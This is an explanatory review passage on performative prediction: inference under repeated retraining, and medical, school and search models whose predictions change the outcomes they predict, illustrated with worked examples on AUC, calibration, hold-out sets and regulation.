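When a model's parameter is a policy, such as a credit score cutoff, the operator may want a confidence interval for it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proved the first central limit theorem for repeated retraining over a fixed number of rounds. The theorem assumes that the operator draws n fresh cases from the current population in every round, that the population depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones, and that the convergence conditions of the 2020 theorem hold.

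Let θₜ be the model after t rounds with unlimited data, and let θ̂ₜ be the model actually fitted from samples. As before, G(θ) is the best fit to the data that θ produces. The error after the next round has two parts:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁ = [θ̂ₜ₊₁ − G(θ̂ₜ)] + [G(θ̂ₜ) − G(θₜ)].

The first bracket is the new sampling error. The second is inherited, because an error in the previous model changed the data from which the next one learned. For a single parameter, suppose that a small change in the deployed model changes the next best fit by g times as much. If new sampling errors have variance σ²/n, the variance of θ̂ₜ is approximately Vₜ/n, where

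Vₜ₊₁ = g²·Vₜ + σ².

Over many rounds, V approaches σ²/(1 − g²). With g = 0.57, this limit is about 1.48σ², so an ordinary 95% interval, which uses only σ², contains the target about 89% of the time.

The operator can estimate g by deploying slightly different models and comparing the resulting data. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, charging slightly different prices in different local markets. Each round requires one variation per parameter, so the method suits a policy with a few parameters better than a large network.

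Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, extended the theorem to models that take one gradient step per round, and tested the intervals in four simulations with 10,000 repetitions each. In two, a lender's interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. The third uses data on students who receive help if a model predicts that they will do poorly. In the fourth, a program learns when a language model should use its slow mode instead of its fast one, based on which mode gave the best of five answers. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the performatively stable model.

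| Simulation | Feedback (g) | Rounds | Interval from one fit | Ordinary interval after retraining | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 6 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 20 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Help for students | 0.13 | 24 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Choice of language-model mode | 0.07 | 55 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

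The 4.4% arises because, under strong feedback, the first interval's target, the best fit to the initial data, is far from the stable model. The interval was calculated correctly and contained that target 95% of the time. Retraining fixes most of this problem, and correcting for inherited error matters only when feedback is strong. In the strong-feedback simulation, the ordinary interval contained its direct target, θₜ, 88.8% of the time, close to the 89% calculated above.

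Gao and colleagues widen both the ordinary and the corrected intervals by B·(εβ/γ)ᵗ, where B is an upper limit on the initial distance from the stable model. As a result, the intervals after retraining contain the stable model more often than they contain θₜ. The added width shrinks quickly with more rounds, but calculating it requires a trustworthy upper limit on ε, which estimating g near the current model does not provide.

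Li and colleagues also show how to narrow the intervals when human labels are scarce. They use a second model to label many additional cases, and use the cases with human labels to correct its average error. They choose the weight on the machine labels to minimise the variance, so poor labels get little weight. In a simulation with weak feedback, these intervals were narrower than those that ignored the machine labels or gave them full weight.

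In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, these intervals shrink faster than the earlier error bound of Perdomo and colleagues when the data have more than two dimensions. With ten-dimensional data, halving the width of the intervals takes four times as many cases per round, and halving the earlier bound takes about 1,000 times as many. But the 95% coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples. Rodemann and colleagues note that corresponding results are still missing for finite samples and for populations that react gradually.

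## How can a model be evaluated once it is in use?

The usual way to check a deployed model is to compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. In medicine this comparison can mislead, because doctors act on a prediction before the outcome occurs. A model can look inaccurate because doctors heeded its warnings and prevented what it predicted. It can also look accurate because doctors withheld care from the patients it predicted would die.

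### Warnings that doctors heed

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the prediction counts as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate as treatment improves.

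The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC (the AUROC of the ECG study), which reflects how well the model ranks patients by risk. Tied scores count one half. For a model that gives only two scores, this works out as

AUC = 1/2 + (h₁ − h₀)/2,

where h₁ is the share of patients with the event who had the higher score, and h₀ is the same share among patients without the event.

Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into equal high-risk and low-risk groups. Without treatment, 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would have a heart attack. Of the 250 heart attacks, 200 would be in the high-risk group, so h₁ is 80%. Of the 750 other patients, 300 would be in that group, so h₀ is 40% and the AUC is 0.70. If doctors treat the high-risk group and cut its risk to 15%, heart attacks fall by half, to 125, and the AUC falls to 0.56. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might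 withdraw a model that was preventing 125 heart attacks.

But changes unrelated to a model's use can also make it less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the average predicted risk of death in 2001 was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Some surgeons may have used the score to prevent deaths, but anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare also improved in those years, so the cause of the growing error is unclear.

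### Predictions that come true because doctors withhold care

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre treats everyone but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good predicted chance of survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But they benefited most from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

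Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half with slow tumours and half with fast ones. The table shows what happens if the survival of patients with fast tumours falls from 40% to 20% without treatment.

| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 500 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 600 | 0.71 |

Under the old policy, 60% of survivors and 40% of those who died had slow tumours, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Under the new policy, the shares are 75% and 33%, which gives an AUC of 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, although a hundred more people die. This can happen even if fast tumours respond no better to the therapy than slow ones, as long as the therapy helps the patients who no longer get it.

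Retraining then strengthens the error. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO, the patient dies, and a model retrained on such cases predicts 0%. If ECMO has since improved, the records will not show the improvement, because no such patient receives ECMO.

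Real records contain many deaths that leave it unclear whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients who had a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited life support or another fatal event occurred before anyone could see whether the brain would recover. A model trained with all these patients labeled as failures to recover largely predicts when doctors will stop treatment. Leaving them out hides disagreement between models, because models with similar AUCs on the other 1,068 patients gave very different probabilities for these 1,429.

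### When a rise in the AUC signals harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give exact conditions for the radiotherapy problem. They call a model, together with its treatment cutoff, *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. They call it *harmful* if any group of patients has worse expected outcomes than under the old treatment policy. Their results rest on three main assumptions:

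- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- The model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature, and doctors now treat only one of the two groups.
- Each group's share of the patients stays the same.

Treatment therefore changes for only one group, and the change in the AUC shows what happened to that group. If the AUC rises, the outcomes of the two groups have moved further apart, which may be good or bad depending on which group changed.

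| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

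The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the heart-attack model in the last. If treatment never harms either group and doctors reserve it for patients predicted to do well, the AUC cannot fall, regardless of how accurate the model was on the old records, so a stable or rising AUC is not evidence of safety. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

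Hospitals rarely meet the three assumptions. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others, most models use many features, and the mix of patients changes. The researchers recommend using the table only to judge a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial.

The table gives a reason to reconsider some poor results, even where it does not strictly apply. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful use of a model might contribute to such results. If alerts had prevented some cases, the missed cases would be a larger share of those that remained. The test does not show whether this happened, and the model may simply have been poor.

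### Why a model that stays calibrated changed nothing

A loss of calibration shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are better off. Checking calibration would have detected the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20% did. But it would also have flagged the heart-attack model, which predicted a 40% risk for a group in which 15% had heart attacks.

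Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a converse, that under their assumptions a model calibrated both before and after deployment is of no use for treatment decisions.

1. If the model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals that group's old outcome rate.
2. If it is also calibrated after deployment, the same prediction equals the group's new outcome rate.
3. The outcome rates of both groups are therefore unchanged.
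4. If doctors changed the treatment of one group, the treatment must have had no effect on that group's outcome.

With more than two kinds of patient, we learn less from the second step, because different patients can share a prediction. Suppose doctors withdraw a treatment from everyone with a predicted survival of 40%. If survival rises to 50% for half of them and falls to 30% for the other half, the model stays calibrated even though half of these patients are worse off. The model still cannot have changed the overall survival rate if the mix of patients stays the same, because the average outcome equals the average prediction both before and after.

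"No use" also refers only to the outcome the model predicts. If radiotherapy had no effect on the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours, withdrawing it would leave the model calibrated while sparing those patients its side effects, as the centre intended.

Retraining can restore calibration without undoing the harm done by an earlier model. A retrained radiotherapy model predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 20% for those with fast-growing ones. With a cutoff of 50%, the centre treats the same patients as before and gets the same outcomes. The new model is calibrated both before and after its release because the release doesn't change who is treated. To detect the harm, an auditor therefore needs outcomes from before the first model was introduced.

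### Hospital models retrained on their own effects

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such retraining with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results of three scenarios:

- A hospital used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once on the resulting records. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it correctly classifies as low-risk.
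- A hospital used a kidney-injury model, then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Preventing one complication also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains. The records then include patients who had the warning signs but survived because of extra care, so a new model trained on them underestimates how dangerous the signs are. The researchers advise hospitals to record whose care the predictions influenced. They simulated how predictions changed care and outcomes, so their figures do not measure what retraining has done in any real hospital.

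Retraining a model even once can do harm. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain blood result die without extra care and 20% die with it, and doctors give extra care when the predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors give extra care and 20% die. Retrained on these outcomes, the model predicts 20%, so doctors stop giving extra care and 40% die. Further retraining alternates between these two results.

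Even if repeated retraining led to a stable score, the results would not necessarily be better. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) give the example of patients whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. If the doctors treat half of these patients at a score of 30%, the average risk becomes 30%, which matches the score, so retraining doesn't change it. A score of 50%, the true risk without treatment, would lead them to treat 83% of the patients and reduce the average risk to about 17%.

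### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 features to predict whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time. The system labelled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk, and school counsellors used the labels to decide whom to help first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) compared the system's eighth-grade scores for about 215,000 students with what happened to them.

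The system ranked students fairly well. On-time graduation rates were 97% for students labelled low-risk, 83% for moderate-risk and just under 70% for high-risk, and the AUC was 0.80. But the predicted chances of graduating were too low. White students with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated around 80% of the time, as did non-white students with a predicted chance of about 60%. A school that helped students with the lowest scores first would therefore have put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

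Acting on the warnings would make the scores look too pessimistic in this way. It could also explain why the AUC was lower than the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system. But so could a poor model, and schools had been helping some students before the system existed, so the table of van Amsterdam and colleagues does not show whether responses to the warnings were the cause.

The researchers looked instead at students close to the cutoff. The system labelled a student high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Students just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates there is evidence that the label had an effect. This method, called regression discontinuity, fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

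Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, a high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with a moderate-risk one (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For moderate-risk against low-risk labels, the estimate from 2,746 students was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped considerably or not at all, so the jump at the Wisconsin cutoff that Farina and Perdomo cite is uncertain. The scores were 45 points too low, and most of that error probably came from the model, because an effect of about five points could not explain it unless the help worked far better for students well below the cutoff.

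Perdomo and colleagues also question whether individual predictions were needed. Using only data on schools and districts, Wisconsin could have identified a group of students at least as suitable for help as those the system chose. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. In October 2023, Wisconsin's education department paused the system to explore data tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students.

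Randomised trials of similar systems have had mixed results. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, early warnings slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no measurable effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the predictions together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

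### Four ways to find out what a model does

To evaluate a model in use, an operator has to learn what would have happened with a different prediction or a different treatment. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Method | What it identifies | Main cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of the model | How access to the model changes outcomes | Years of work at many sites | One group may miss a benefit, or the other may suffer a harm |
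| Group managed without the score | Risk under usual care, for use in retraining | The group loses the benefit of the score | Random selection usually means no individual consent |
| Small random changes to predictions | How today's predictions affect later ones | Slightly less accurate predictions | Some people near a cutoff get the wrong decision |
| Prediction under a stated treatment | Each patient's expected outcome with and without treatment | Trial data or detailed treatment records | Hidden bias can direct treatment to the wrong patients |

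**Randomised trials.** Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of a model's safety. Such a trial gives the model to some caregivers, teams or hospitals but not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Randomising individual patients would be cheaper, but a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently too. A trial that randomised patients would need about 1,100 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25% to 20%. A trial that randomised hospitals with 100 patients each would need about three times as many patients, or 33 hospitals per group, if 2% of the variation in outcomes lay between hospitals.

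Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date, and that the result may not hold at other hospitals. A trial also tests the model and its users together. Liu and colleagues describe a trial that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that recommended programmes for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so the trial could provide little evidence about their quality.

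Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that a hospital withhold the score from a random group of patients, who can still receive the same treatments, and retrain the model only on their data. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated. The group should be only as large as an accurate model requires, because its members go without the score.

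The researchers prove that with this method the total cost need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N patients. A rough calculation gives the same rate. Let one unit of cost be what a patient loses by going without the score. If the hospital updates the score u times and withholds it from n patients before each update, the total cost, ignoring constants, is

u·n + N/n + N/u.

The first term is the loss to the patients without a score, the second comes from fitting each model to only n patients, and the third comes from drift between updates. The sum is lowest when u and n both equal N^(1/3), which makes each term N^(2/3). For a million patients, that means 100 updates, each with a group of 100 patients without a score, or 1% of all patients in total. A method with a lasting bias causes a loss proportional to N, which exceeds this sum once N is large enough. Haidar-Wehbe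 and colleagues conclude that their method generally has no competitive alternative, but their comparison leaves out methods whose bias disappears as data accumulate.

Their main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the group without scores would get the usual care, but doctors would choose less accurately which of them should take aspirin, so more of them would develop the condition. The researchers argue that refusing to accept this harm is often unethical, because the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everyone.

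Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, agree that hold-out sets are generally necessary but take the objections more seriously. Doctors have a duty to use any accurate score that could help their patient. Random selection gives the best data, but asking for consent would bias the sample, because volunteers differ from other patients. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or regions treats neighbours alike, but makes patients' care depend on where they live. If missing the score could seriously harm patients, even consent may not justify withholding it. A trial's control group is easier to defend, as long as nobody yet knows whether the model helps.

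**Small random changes.** A search engine may contain so many connected models that its engineers cannot list every route by which a prediction might come back as an input. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, therefore add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether the noise affects the model's next prediction for the same case. The noise is independent of everything else, so any such effect must be feedback. If raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by b units, a regression of tomorrow's predictions on the noise estimates b with a standard error of

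s / (σ·√n),

where s is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, σ that of the noise, and n the number of cases. With 100,000 cases and noise a tenth as large as the natural variation, the standard error is about 0.03. If today's prediction explains 90% of the variation in tomorrow's, allowing for it reduces the error to 0.01.

Wager and colleagues tested a version of the method for responses that curve or jump, using about 100,000 records from a Google search classifier to which they had added artificial feedback. The method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, but the test does not show how much feedback the live system had. The method also does not distinguish good feedback from bad, and it misses any effect on outcomes that never reaches the model's inputs. A hospital could instead compare the noise with patients' outcomes, but it would learn mainly about patients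 whom the noise pushed across a treatment cutoff, much as the Wisconsin study provided evidence about students near the cutoff.

An ordinary medical model predicts what will happen under the treatment patients usually get, and its predictions go wrong when that treatment changes. A model can instead predict each patient's outcome under every available option. In the radiotherapy example, it would predict 40% survival with treatment and 20% without for patients with fast-growing tumours. If the figures for slow-growing tumours were 60% and 55%, doctors could see that radiotherapy raises survival by 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours but only 5 for slow-growing ones. If they withdrew it from anyone, it would be from patients with slow-growing tumours. These predictions can stay correct after doctors act on them, because each one already specifies the treatment.

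They are difficult to estimate. The medical centre had given everyone radiotherapy, so its records contained no evidence of what happens without it. Where records include both treated and untreated patients, analysts can use importance weighting, but as with selective labels, it fails if doctors acted on information missing from the records. Data from randomised trials of the treatment avoid this problem, but few trials are large and detailed enough to produce separate estimates for many kinds of patient. Chislett and colleagues add that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure to record which treatments a score prompted.

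### Rules for products that keep learning

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that medical regulation traditionally assumes a fixed product. Regulators have responded to changing models in different ways. In the 2023 version of their paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote that the European Union treated each update of a risk model as a new product that needed its own approval, while the United States let developers update a model without requesting approval again. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, by April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration's principles were that developers should describe certain expected updates in the original application and monitor the product after release. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs.

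Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the monitoring in the US principles and in a 2023 paper by the European Medicines Agency focuses on predictive performance. The radiotherapy model, whose AUC rose as more patients died, would pass such monitoring, while the heart-attack model would raise concerns. They suggest that regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well. But comparing outcomes before and after a model's release is unreliable if other policies changed at the same time, so monitoring outcomes would not replace a trial.
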